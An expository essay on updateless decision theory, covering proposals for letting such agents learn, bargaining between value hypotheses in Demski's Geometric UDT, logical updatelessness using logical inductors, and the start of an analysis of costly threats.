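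Demski argues that UDT needs to change because it doesn't reliably learn which decision problem it is facing, as a realistic agent must. Possibilities that a UDT agent has already ruled out can keep determining its choices, whatever it sees. The claim that UDT solves the problems it was designed for, such as Omega's, therefore assumes an ability to learn that the theory doesn't provide.

### Letting old facts count

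Demski suggests a condition that he calls Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₜ the probabilities it would have at time *t* if it updated on everything it had seen by then. At time *t* the agent follows UDT with P_f(*t*) in place of P₀. The time *f*(*t*) may lag behind *t* but must eventually pass any given time. So the agent is updateless about recent facts but updates on old ones.

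For instance, an agent might always use the beliefs it had at a tenth of its present age. Suppose it is 100 weeks old when Omega first announces tails. It pays every week until it is 1,000 weeks old, when the beliefs it uses include the result. It has then paid 900 times and lost $90,000. If Omega turns up that same week with a new coin, the agent pays again, because the beliefs it had at 100 weeks don't include the new toss, though they must include enough about Omega for it to understand the game.

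The condition doesn't specify how long the lag should be. An agent with no lag satisfies it and is an updating agent. Demski claims only that UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, not that every rational agent must meet the condition.

He also considers keeping UDT and restricting the prior. What he calls Learning-UDT requires that, for every *n*, all the agent's decisions after some point are the best ones according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be best under both the original prior and each updated version. No agent can meet this requirement with Omega's weekly visits, since paying is always best under P₀ and refusing is best under every later set of beliefs. The prior would have to rule out such endless links between branches. Whether any prior can do that and still be broad enough to learn from is an open problem.

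In a dialogue at the end of the essay, an imaginary critic rejects both repairs. The critic argues that an agent that eventually updates is dynamically inconsistent, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. An agent whose prior rules out lasting links between branches is deluded, unless the world really has none. The critic adds that UDT departs from the best action in the agent's actual branch only when it has a good reason to, so a rule that forces the agent to learn would make it ignore those reasons.

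Demski grants that nothing in reality forbids Lizard World. He compares assuming that such links are limited with the common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no fatal traps. Nobody thinks the no-traps assumption is literally true, but without something like it an agent can't safely explore. He also says that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself anyway, out of ignorance, and that in 2024 he knew of no theorem to the contrary. Demski and colleagues sketched such theorems the following year, but these evaluate every policy using the agent's prior, so the agent can't use them to check whether that prior is any good.

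Demski's main reply is that a reason supplied by the prior may not be a good one. In a textbook problem it is good, because the author stipulates that the coin is fair. The critic answers that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is its best description of reality. Demski replies that this is true only when the agent compares its prior with beliefs it can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of the beliefs she will have next year.

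The critic can also reply that an updateless Alice can plan in advance how to respond to whatever Bob turns out to believe. But she then has to represent every belief Bob might have, and Bob's mind may be as large as hers.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with a prior that leaves something out. Someone playing a board game, for example, may never have thought of one of the rules, and so has given it no probability, not even a low one. When the rule does occur to them, zeroing and rescaling can't produce a probability for it, because there is none to rescale. Macé and colleagues call such a discovery awareness growth. They worry that an early artificial general intelligence might hastily commit to a policy and later think of something that would have led it to choose differently.

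An updateless agent can respond in two ways when it discovers a possibility it hadn't considered. A closed-minded agent sticks to its old plan. This keeps it consistent, but the plan may now be a bad one, and sometimes it can't be carried out, as when a new rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the new possibility, then follows the policy that is best under that prior. It changes the list of possibilities and their starting weights, but it does not condition on its evidence.

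Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other dares, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first and can predict her perfectly. He dares if she would swerve in response, and otherwise swerves. Alice therefore plans to dare no matter what he does, and expects never to see him dare.

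He dares. It only now occurs to Alice that some drivers are crazy and dare no matter what she would do. Let *c* be the weight she thinks she should have given to crazy drivers at the start.

| Alice's response to a dare | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | He swerves: 0 | They crash: −10 | −10*c* |
| Swerve | He dares: −1 | He dares: −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if *c* is above 1/10. If Alice thinks she should have treated the two kinds of driver as equally likely, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thinks *c* should have been 0.05, daring is worth −0.5 and she dares. She is then certain to crash, because the other driver has already dared. A normal driver would have foreseen her choice and swerved. Whatever *c* is, an updating Alice swerves because she knows the other driver has dared, while a closed-minded Alice dares.

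Open-mindedness can hurt Alice when *c* is above 1/10. A normal driver can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve. So he dares, and Alice gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues define a variant that refuses to revise its plan whenever revision would let somebody exploit it in this way, but that agent crashes into every crazy driver. They show that no version can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the best policy under its revised prior, and they prefer the version that an adversary can sometimes exploit.

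They leave open how the agent should choose its new prior. A popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If rain was twice as likely as snow before the agent thought of hail, it is still twice as likely afterward. Critics point out that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

Open-mindedness of this kind doesn't help with Omega's weekly visits. The agent always knew that the coin might land tails, so seeing tails adds nothing to its list of possibilities, and it goes on paying. It also doesn't remove Lizard World from a prior that contained lizards from the start. The agent would have to discover a better principle for setting priors to do that. Macé and colleagues think it should probably be free to act on such a discovery, but they don't work out the details. The term has since broadened, and LessWrong's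 definition of *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, covers any theory that allows some changes in the probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's proposal for which changes the theory should allow starts from uncertainty about which prior is right. Suppose engineers know exactly what people want and can build a machine that runs UDT, but have only narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. The machine will be able to work out which is correct. If it gives each candidate half the weight forever, the wrong one may lead it to do something people regard as a catastrophe. So the engineers want it to update on this question, even if they want it to be updateless about coin flips. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

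Values raise the same difficulty, as an example in Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows. Before switching on a superintelligent machine, people know that humans value either only puppies or only rainbows, with even odds. The machine can find out which within three seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one they don't value is worth nothing.

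| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine checks what people value, then makes it. It never updates its prior, but its response to each observation affects only the world where it makes that observation. This meets the usual condition for an updateless agent to act as an updating agent would.

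In the second version, both sets of values also cover the other world. If people value puppies, they want puppies in the rainbow world that might have been as much as in the puppy world. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
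| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |

UDT now makes rainbows in both worlds, so people get no puppies even if they value them. The machine can still learn what people value, but what it learns doesn't change what it does.

Demski argues that the real world can contain facts about an unreal one, because one world can contain good proxies for another. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Caring about a world that isn't real also doesn't seem especially strange. A person who hates torture may hope that nobody would torture anyone even in a world where people had come to approve of it. One could build the machine to ignore nosy values, but Demski objects that human values may be nosy.

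### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. In the mathematician John Nash's standard solution, each party's fallback is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The solution picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks, among those that leave nobody below their fallback. Unlike a sum, the product is zero if any party gains nothing, so a large gain for one party can't make up for leaving another with none.

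The 2024 essay contains an early sketch of this idea, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. In it, Omega visits five times, using one coin, and the agent starts with $500. The heads branch and the tails branch bargain over how often to pay, and both have nothing if they fail to agree.

| Payments | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
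| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, which is close to what many people feel like doing. But the result depends on the fallback. If each branch could keep its original $500 by refusing a deal, every payment would leave the tails branch worse off, so it would agree to none. Demski acknowledges that a branch that only loses has no reason to bargain, and imagines the payments as one part of a larger deal.

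*Geometric UDT* takes as its fallback the policy that an updating agent would follow. The machine then picks the policy that maximises

(EU₁(π) − EU₁(fallback)) × (EU₂(π) − EU₂(fallback)) × …,

where EU₁ is the expected utility of policy π if the first hypothesis is true, and so on. Demski also suggests weighting each factor by the hypothesis's prior probability. Since no hypothesis may fall below its fallback, people who value puppies do at least as well as they would have with an updating machine.

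A commenter noticed that the formula must state that restriction explicitly. Without it, in the first version of the example, a machine that makes the wrong thing in both worlds scores (0 − 100) × (0 − 90) = 9,000, while the best policy scores zero.

In the second version, the rule recommends the fallback, which is to make what people value. This is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Let *s* be the amount of rainbow-making across the two worlds, from 0 (no rainbows in either) to 2 (only rainbows in both). A policy is then worth 100*s* under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − *s*) under the puppy hypothesis. The fallback has *s* = 1. Increasing *s* lowers the value under the puppy hypothesis, and decreasing it lowers the value under the rainbow hypothesis. The fallback is therefore already Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy is better under one hypothesis without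 being worse under the other.

So there is nothing to bargain over, and the fallback alone prevents the all-rainbow outcome. The rule also doesn't require the machine to respond to what people value, because making the opposite in each world, or half of each in both, also has *s* = 1 and gives the same 100 and 90.

Bargaining makes some difference if the worlds differ in what they are good for. Suppose the rainbow world can yield 100 from rainbows or 90 from puppies, as before, but the puppy world can yield 200 from rainbows or 60 from puppies.

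| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Make what people don't value | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 60 | 80 |

UDT would choose rainbows everywhere. Demski's rule chooses the policy in the middle row, which beats the fallback under both hypotheses and has the largest product of gains, 100 × 30 = 3,000. Under this policy, people who love rainbows get a world full of puppies, in return for rainbows in a puppy world that doesn't exist. They should be content with this if their values are nosy in the way the example assumes. But if the machine has misjudged how much they care about other worlds, they lose everything they have in a trade like the payment to Omega.

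Demski also describes the remedy as a change of prior. Under general conditions, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility for some weights on the hypotheses. An agent that bargains therefore still behaves like an updateless agent, but with what he calls a fair prior in place of its honest one. In his second version, the fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 50%. With those weights, all four policies are worth about 94.7. The machine is then indifferent between doing what people value and making only rainbows, so it still needs the bargaining rule to break the tie.

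### Is making only rainbows a mistake?

Some commenters on *Geometric UDT* thought the machine should simply make rainbows. One argued that if both sets of values give the two worlds equal weight, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and rainbows are easier to make. On this view, the example looks wrong because people's values have more structure than it allows for. People want to settle what they value by a process they trust, rather than by putting fixed odds on some true list of values, and a machine built to follow that process wouldn't treat the question as a bet.

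Demski replies that "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" could mean two things. If it is a complete description of what people want, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. If it describes their uncertainty about values they already have, he thinks they should want a guarantee in terms of those values, and he claims that his rule serves their true values better, whatever those are.

The claim holds against an updating machine but not against the machine that makes only rainbows. In Demski's second version, people who value rainbows get 200 from that machine and 100 from his. Compared with the rainbow machine, his rule protects people if they value puppies, but gives them less if they value rainbows and 5 less on average. Somebody may well want this protection, since getting none of what one values is a terrible outcome. But maximising expected utility by the honest prior gives no reason to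 choose it, as Demski seems to recognise when he likens his argument to the frequentist search for guarantees about an unknown quantity.

Another commenter proposed that the engineers change the machine's goal instead, telling it to match its output to the values it observes locally rather than promote those values everywhere. This removes the nosiness and restores the first version of the example, but it overrides people's values if those values extend to other worlds.

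Demski points out another weakness of bargaining. Suppose two of the hypotheses have exactly opposite goals, one to have as many pigeons as possible and the other as few as possible. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so any policy that leaves neither below its fallback gives both a gain of zero. That makes the whole product zero for every such policy, however improbable the two hypotheses are. In the example where bargaining made a difference, the score of 3,000 becomes 3,000 × 0 × 0, the same as for the fallback, and the machine no longer has a reason to make a trade that helps both the puppy and the rainbow hypotheses.

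If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no deals are possible, because anything that helps one hypothesis hurts another. Demski expects this to be common when a machine learns values from a very broad range of possibilities. He suggests requiring agreement only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the true human values. Someone would then have to decide which hypotheses belong to the coalition, which is again a choice of prior.

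### Consistency against learning

Cole Wyeth doubts that the strong form of the project is worth saving. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), he traces UDT to a demand for consistency that he otherwise accepts. Bayesians require a person's beliefs to fit together, so that the person won't accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and new beliefs to fit the old ones and the evidence. These rules don't determine which prior to start from. Wyeth thinks this matters little for agents that update, because in practice people with different reasonable priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence.

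UDT also demands consistency in the agent's plans, so every later decision must fit the policy that looked best at the start. As a result, evidence can no longer lead agents with different priors to act alike. Wyeth would not build a robot this way, because an agent whose starting beliefs were bad enough will follow a foolish strategy forever, even after it has learned that those beliefs were wrong.

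He also asks when "the start" is. He spent a week asking people who work on UDT and found no agreement. One answer is the earliest point imaginable, before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its code when deciding whether to create it. But then the agent must act on the beliefs of something that knew nothing about the universe. A more modest answer is the moment when the agent first knew the basic facts about its world. But then it could apparently have committed itself to a policy at that moment, without a special theory. Wyeth says it didn't because no real agent can think through every possible commitment at birth, so it has to make most of them retroactively.

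His alternative is son of EDT, an agent that uses EDT to choose a policy based on everything it knows at the time. If it already knows it is on Earth when it commits to a policy, it gives Lizard World no weight.

The remedy works only if the agent waits. An updating agent that can modify itself may do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing, and it will then be stuck with its early beliefs, just as an updateless agent is stuck with its prior. Wyeth advises against giving a new agent the means to modify itself unless somebody can undo its changes and restart it. If the agent has time to learn first, its commitments will probably be sensible.

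An agent that commits early has poor information, but the longer it waits, the more coin tosses it will have already seen the results of, and it will refuse to pay on all of those.

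## Can an agent be updateless about mathematics it has already worked out?

An agent can also learn things by calculating, without observing anything new. Later in 2009, Nesov described a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega checks whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even or odd instead of tossing a coin. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent that would hand over $100 for an even digit.

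Before the agent works out the digit, it is in a state of logical uncertainty, meaning it doesn't know a mathematical fact that is already settled. It has no reason to expect odd rather than even, so it gives each a probability of one half and values a policy of paying at $4,950. Once it has calculated that the digit is 8, it values paying at −$100. An agent that updates on its own calculations is therefore dynamically inconsistent about digits, just as it was about coins.

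Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the 10,000th digit of pi couldn't have been odd, so an agent that pays gives up $100 for the sake of something impossible. Nesov devised the puzzle to attack the intuition that this difference matters.

One reader pointed out that Omega could look up the digit beforehand and play only when it stood to collect. Nesov replied that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. To make sure of this, the agent could name a position at random before it hears the rules. If it named 10,001, it would be in luck, since that digit is 5. But the random choice of position then replaces the coin toss, and the branch with the reward is a logically possible world in which the agent named another number. The case is harder when the position is fixed and only the mathematics is in doubt.

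### What Omega has to imagine

Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is odd. Omega then has to predict what the agent would do if the digit were even. It could run a copy of the agent and tell the copy that the digit is even, but a copy that can calculate the digit doesn't have to believe this. If the copy gets 5, it knows that it is inside Omega's prediction, where paying loses no real money. One LessWrong user concluded that the agent should do the calculation and pay only if the answer contradicts Omega. The agent then collects the reward when the digit is odd and keeps its $100 when the digit is even.

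Nesov's Omega prevents this by operating on the agent's program. It finds the part that calculates whether the digit is odd and replaces the result with "false". The copy then calculates "even", just as the agent would if the digit really were even. The average value of each policy, with odd and even at one half each, depends on which kind of prediction Omega makes:

| Policy when asked for $100 | Omega changes only what it tells the copy | Omega changes the copy's calculation too |
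|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | +$5,000 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

It isn't clear how Omega should separate the fact it changes from the rest of mathematics. One reader asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0, and how anyone would compute what an agent would do if 0 were odd. The reader concluded that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega was programmed. Nesov thought the cases differed in degree. The parity of a distant digit affects very little else that an agent knows, so Omega can isolate it, whereas the evenness of a small number affects far more.

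Dai suggested a reading that needs no impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by running an altered copy of the agent, an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent is itself the altered copy, so it should act as if it didn't know. This is similar to the argument that the agent might be Omega's simulation, and it has the same limitation, since Omega may predict without running anything.

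### A program that will know the answer

The case for paying doesn't depend on the details of Omega's surgery. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that has to write a program to play on its behalf in a game that uses the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will have enough computing power to do so. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Agreeing to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI agrees. By the time the program plays, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, but it still has to pay if asked. To agree with the AI that wrote it, the program needs a "logical prior" that never changes, whatever the program proves.

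It's less clear that the agent should pay when the fact is that obvious. A comment on the same post considers a coin that is a statement like "1 ≠ 1". Even a CDT agent with every opportunity to commit beforehand wouldn't have committed to paying, because it would always have known how this coin falls. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a workshop in September 2013, contrasts a "stupid" agent that can't compute the result, and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one that can.

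An agent can be updateless about a coin by judging its policies from a time before the toss, when nobody could have known how it would land. The digit has no such time, because it was always fixed and the agent just hadn't computed it yet. So to be updateless about mathematics, an agent has to judge its policies from some earlier state of its own reasoning. It needs probabilities for mathematical claims it had not settled at that stage, and it needs to know what would follow if one of the false ones were true. But it can't go back to knowing no mathematics, because it has to multiply 0.5 by 10,000 to work out that paying is worth $4,950. It therefore also needs a rule for which of its later results it may use. Dai used the name "mathematical intuition" for whatever would provide most of this.

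### Prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory is little help, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The claim that a given digit of pi is even therefore has a probability of zero or one from the start.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues found a way around this with logical induction, a method that treats beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner gives to the statement. Each day, a slow but reliable process proves a few more statements, and the reasoner publishes new prices. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make an unlimited profit from the reasoner's prices while risking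 only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could spend $50 on one share for each of a thousand digits. About a hundred of the statements would be true, so the trader would collect about $100 and could repeat this forever. To stop it, the reasoner has to raise the price to about 10 cents. A price of 15 cents would let another trader profit by selling. If no fast program can predict the distant digits better than chance, the price stays near 10 cents until a proof shows what the digit is. By the same argument, the price of "this digit is even" settles near 50 cents.

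In the limit, the prices of any reasoner that meets the definition obey the laws of logic, so a statement is never priced higher than something it implies. Such a reasoner also learns patterns well before anyone proves them, and it learns to trust its future prices more than its current ones. Garrabrant and his colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the definition, but it is far too slow to use.

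In the problem with Omega, an updateless agent seems to need the prices from an early day, which reflect a good deal of arithmetic but still give the claim about the 10,000th digit a probability of one half.

### Actions the agent didn't take

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) starts from two obstacles Garrabrant had found to building a decision theory on logical inductors. The first arises even when an agent has nothing to be updateless about.

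An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and uses the market to estimate how much it will have after each choice. A trader that owns most of the market's money bets that the agent will have $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes the five. The bet about the five is correct, and the market cancels the bet about the ten because the agent didn't take it. The trader has lost nothing, so it can make the same bets in every later round, and the agent never discovers its mistake.

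Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then teaches it to take the ten, but some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Random trials can also mislead the agent. Suppose it gets a much larger reward if a predictor that shares its beliefs is confident the agent will take the five. The predictor can't foresee the random trials, so in those trials the prediction stays the same whichever note the agent takes. The agent concludes that its choice has no effect on the prediction, settles on the ten, and loses the larger reward.

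A deterministic agent has to consider impossible worlds even if it isn't updateless about mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the word "counterpossible" for a question about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, so the question of what would happen if it returned a different one is counterpossible. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both "I would get $10" and "I would get nothing". Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs some account of counterpossibles, and discuss two attempts, one using graphs and the other searching for proofs.

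### A bit that only the agent knows

Garrabrant's other obstacle is counterfactual mugging in a form that a logical inductor can play. The agent knows a random bit, 0 or 1, and the predictor doesn't, although the predictor is better at everything else. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also receives up to 100, depending on how confidently the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. With a confident and accurate predictor, the payoffs are:

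| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if the bit is 0, otherwise 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The agent takes 10 every time. When the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0, and when the bit is 0, it doesn't care about the prediction.

Garrabrant thought that the problem looked contrived but came up constantly, for instance when poker players bluff or when people with nothing to hide say "no comment". An ordinary updateless agent would go back to its prior over the bit and choose the second policy, but a logical inductor has no such prior. A Bayesian agent's later beliefs are its prior plus its evidence, whereas an inductor's early prices, including those for statements about what each policy would lead to, are just worse than its later ones.

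The 2017 proposal considers whether solving the first obstacle would also solve this one. It assumes that the agent has a system of axioms that can prove what utility another strategy would have given it, and that the agent trusts those proofs at least as much as its own intuition. Under these assumptions, it offers a "somewhat plausible substitute" for updatelessness. But nobody has supplied such a system, so the proposal shows only how the two obstacles are connected.

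### Looking for an earlier state of belief

After the logical induction paper, *universal inductors* set out a plan for a logically updateless version of UDT. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is never shown any proofs. Since it has never learned the digits of pi, it might serve as a prior over them.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a universal inductor doesn't make an agent updateless about mathematics. A powerful universal inductor favours sequences that a short program can produce, and a short program can produce pi. A sequence that agrees with pi for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where the change comes. Specifying one position among the first trillion typically takes about 40 bits, which cuts the sequence's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Paying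 makes sense only if the agent gives the odd digit a weight of at least 1 in 101, so the agent refuses. The inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory describes its world but not about how a calculation will come out.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* points out that such an agent might still do well. Because it is sure of the true digit, it can adopt a policy of paying whenever it sees a wrong one, at almost no expected cost. This is the policy in the middle row of the earlier table, and it has the same weakness. If the digit were different, the agent's calculation would also come out differently, so the agent wouldn't recognize the digit as wrong.

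Demski's workaround in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) is much simpler. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy for using the prices from a longer run. If the short run prices the claim about the 10,000th digit at one half, the agent chooses a policy of paying, and it still pays after the longer run finds that the digit is 8. If the short run has already established that 2 + 2 = 4, the agent won't pay on a bet about that.

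Suppose, for example, that Omega has published its prediction program, which is very long. Before studying it, the agent thinks Omega is as likely to reward agents that would refuse to pay as those that would pay. The agent can work out both the digit and what the program does.

| Results the agent lets its choice depend on | Average value |
|---|---|
| Neither | $2,500 |
| The digit only | $2,500 |
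| Both, refusing whenever it knows the digit is even | $2,500 |
| What the program does, but not the digit | $4,975 |

The agent in the bottom row pays if Omega rewards payers, which is worth $4,950, and refuses if Omega rewards refusers, which is worth $5,000. It does best because it uses one mathematical result fully and ignores another. A short run of the inductor can choose this policy only if it already distinguishes between the roles of the two results.

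The essay presents the method as only a workaround, with little promise of the insight one would want from a real solution. It leaves open how long the short run should be. Too short a run will produce poor guesses about what each policy leads to, while a longer one will have settled more of the facts on which Omega might base its game.

### How much to forget

Martín Soto worked on this question with Demski as a research fellow in the summer of 2023. With Alex Appel, they wrote a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which uses logical inductors to represent an agent that keeps learning mathematics while it decides. One reader described the model as an ecosystem of participants that together improve a shared data structure. The researchers had hoped to reconcile learning with the strategic advantages of not updating. Soto later wrote that the framework had made the conflict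 look more fundamental, because it leaves what exactly the agent should update on as a free parameter.

His example is the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that might meet Omega has a reason not to let its choices depend on this digit, but knowing the digit could be useful in ways it can't foresee. If it could foresee them, there would be no conflict. For example, an agent that expected only a quiz-show question about the digit could plan to calculate it for the quiz and still pay Omega. Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents avoid learning things. He thinks such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said he had caricatured it a little for a general audience. But he thinks the agent still has to decide which results may affect which actions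 before it knows the results.

The agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then choosing what to use. If what it has learned affects that choice, it has already updated; otherwise, it is choosing from a more ignorant state. Another LessWrong user describes the problem in terms of forgetting. In the original theory, the agent picks its policy from maximal ignorance, so it doesn't have to decide how much to know. A real agent that ignorant couldn't compute a policy or even write one down, so it has to forget less. Forgetting something means handing the decision to a more ignorant agent, and the real agent must choose which one.

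This choice requires judgement about particular facts, and nobody has given a general rule for it. Open-minded updatelessness offers some guidance on new possibilities, but that guidance doesn't cover a digit whose two possible values the agent has considered from the start.

### Can an impossible world make sense?

Even with the right state of ignorance, the agent has to assign consequences to the branch where the digit is odd. Soto, in *On the use of impossible worlds*, argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone asks a mathematician what would have happened had Fermat's Last Theorem been false, a sensible answer is that a certain unusual kind of elliptic curve would exist. "Then 1 would equal 0" is also correct, but it isn't what the person wanted to know. The sensible answer gives them the rules of thumb that people used to explore the question while it was open.

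On this account, talking about what might have been always means rearranging one's beliefs about the actual world. Soto follows the philosopher W. V. Quine, who saw all beliefs as one web. Changing a belief at the edge, such as one about today's weather, affects few others, while changing one near the centre, such as 2 + 2 = 4, affects nearly all of them. The web has no sharp line between the merely false and the impossible. Soto goes further and claims that impossible worlds are useful largely because nobody can reduce them to a formal system.

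I find this convincing as a description of what mathematicians do, and it supports Nesov's view that the digit differs from the coin only in degree. But it raises a problem for anyone who wants to build an updateless agent. If the meaning of "suppose the digit were odd" depends on the web of whoever supposes it, the agent and Omega may suppose different things, and the reward depends on Omega's version.

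### Updating on mathematics but not on observations

In a discussion of Soto's work, one commenter proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but update on everything it calculates. It would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss and do well in real-life Newcomb-like problems. It would lose money to an Omega that used digits of pi instead of a coin, but such games are surely rare, and an agent that expected one could commit itself in advance. The commenter also thought that such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. According to Soto, Herrmann goes further and would drop talk of counterfactuals and have the agent update on everything.

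In one of his two replies, Soto followed Quine in denying that anyone can separate calculation sharply from observation. A pocket calculator's user, for instance, learns a mathematical result by looking at the display. The commenter answered that a designer can simply specify a prior over universes and let the agent update on whatever it computes internally, which seems good enough for building an agent.

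Soto's other reply was that the same structure appears whenever agents predict one another's reasoning. The commenter asked for a realistic example in which being updateless about mathematics helps, and the card game between Alice and Bob provides one. Suppose that instead of shuffling, the dealer gives Alice a High card if a distant digit of pi is odd and a Low card if it is even. Neither player knows the digit when the game begins. If Alice's card is Low, it is mathematically impossible for it to have been High. But Bob's guess about a hidden card still depends on what Alice would do with each card, just as it would if the dealer had shuffled. To work this out, he only needs to understand how Alice responds to a card, and doesn't have to imagine different mathematics.

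Suppose Alice follows the commenter's rule and has time to calculate the digit. Calculating it harms her just as looking at the card harms an Alice who updates on what she sees, so she would pay up to 25¢ to be unable to do it. An agent that follows the rule can therefore be better off not calculating a digit, even one that neither player had reason to care about.

If Bob has also worked out the digit, he knows the card whatever Alice does, and her calculation no longer harms her. So whether she can safely use a piece of mathematics depends on what Bob has worked out and what he expects her to do with it, and she can find that out only by thinking about Bob.

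## Does updatelessness help agents who bargain with or threaten each other?

In the card game, Bob only guesses, and he has nothing to gain from Alice's choice of policy. When two agents bargain with or threaten each other, each also wants to influence what the other does. An updateless agent has a clear advantage in these situations if the other agent updates.

### A threat that is costly to carry out

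Suppose Bob can steal something from Alice that is worth 10 to each of them. She warns him that if he does, she will punish him, which would leave her 20 worse off and him 50 worse off. Bob steals it anyway. Alice can't get back what he took, so punishing him leaves her at −30 and letting it go leaves her at −10. If Alice updates on the theft, she lets it go. Bob can foresee this, so her warning doesn't deter him.

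An updateless Alice judges both policies from before the theft. If her policy is to let the theft go, Bob will certainly steal and she will lose 10. If her policy is to punish him, he will probably leave her alone, because stealing would bring him 10 − 50 = −40. But he might be desperate, or think she is bluffing. Let *q* be the probability that he steals despite the threat. With the policy of punishing, she loses 30*q* on average, so punishing is the better policy if *q* is below 1/3.

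| Probability of theft despite the threat | Policy of punishing | Policy of letting it go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.5 | −10 |
| 0.20 | −6 | −10 |
| 0.33 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.60 | −18 | −10 |

If Alice loses *L* from a theft and a further *C* from punishing it, the threat is worthwhile only if *q* is below *L*/(*L* + *C*). If she lost 90 instead of 20 by punishing Bob, *q* would have to be below 1/10. The threshold also falls if Bob might not steal even without a threat. If he would steal only 60% of the time without one, Alice would lose 6 on average by letting thefts go, so with *C* at 20, *q* would have to be below 1/5.

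Alice doesn't have to punish every theft. Bob gains 10 by stealing and loses 50 if she punishes him, so he should leave her alone if he expects punishment more than one time in five. If she punishes one theft in four, she loses 15 per theft on average instead of 30. If this weaker threat deters him as often as certain punishment would, it benefits her as long as *q* is below 2/3.

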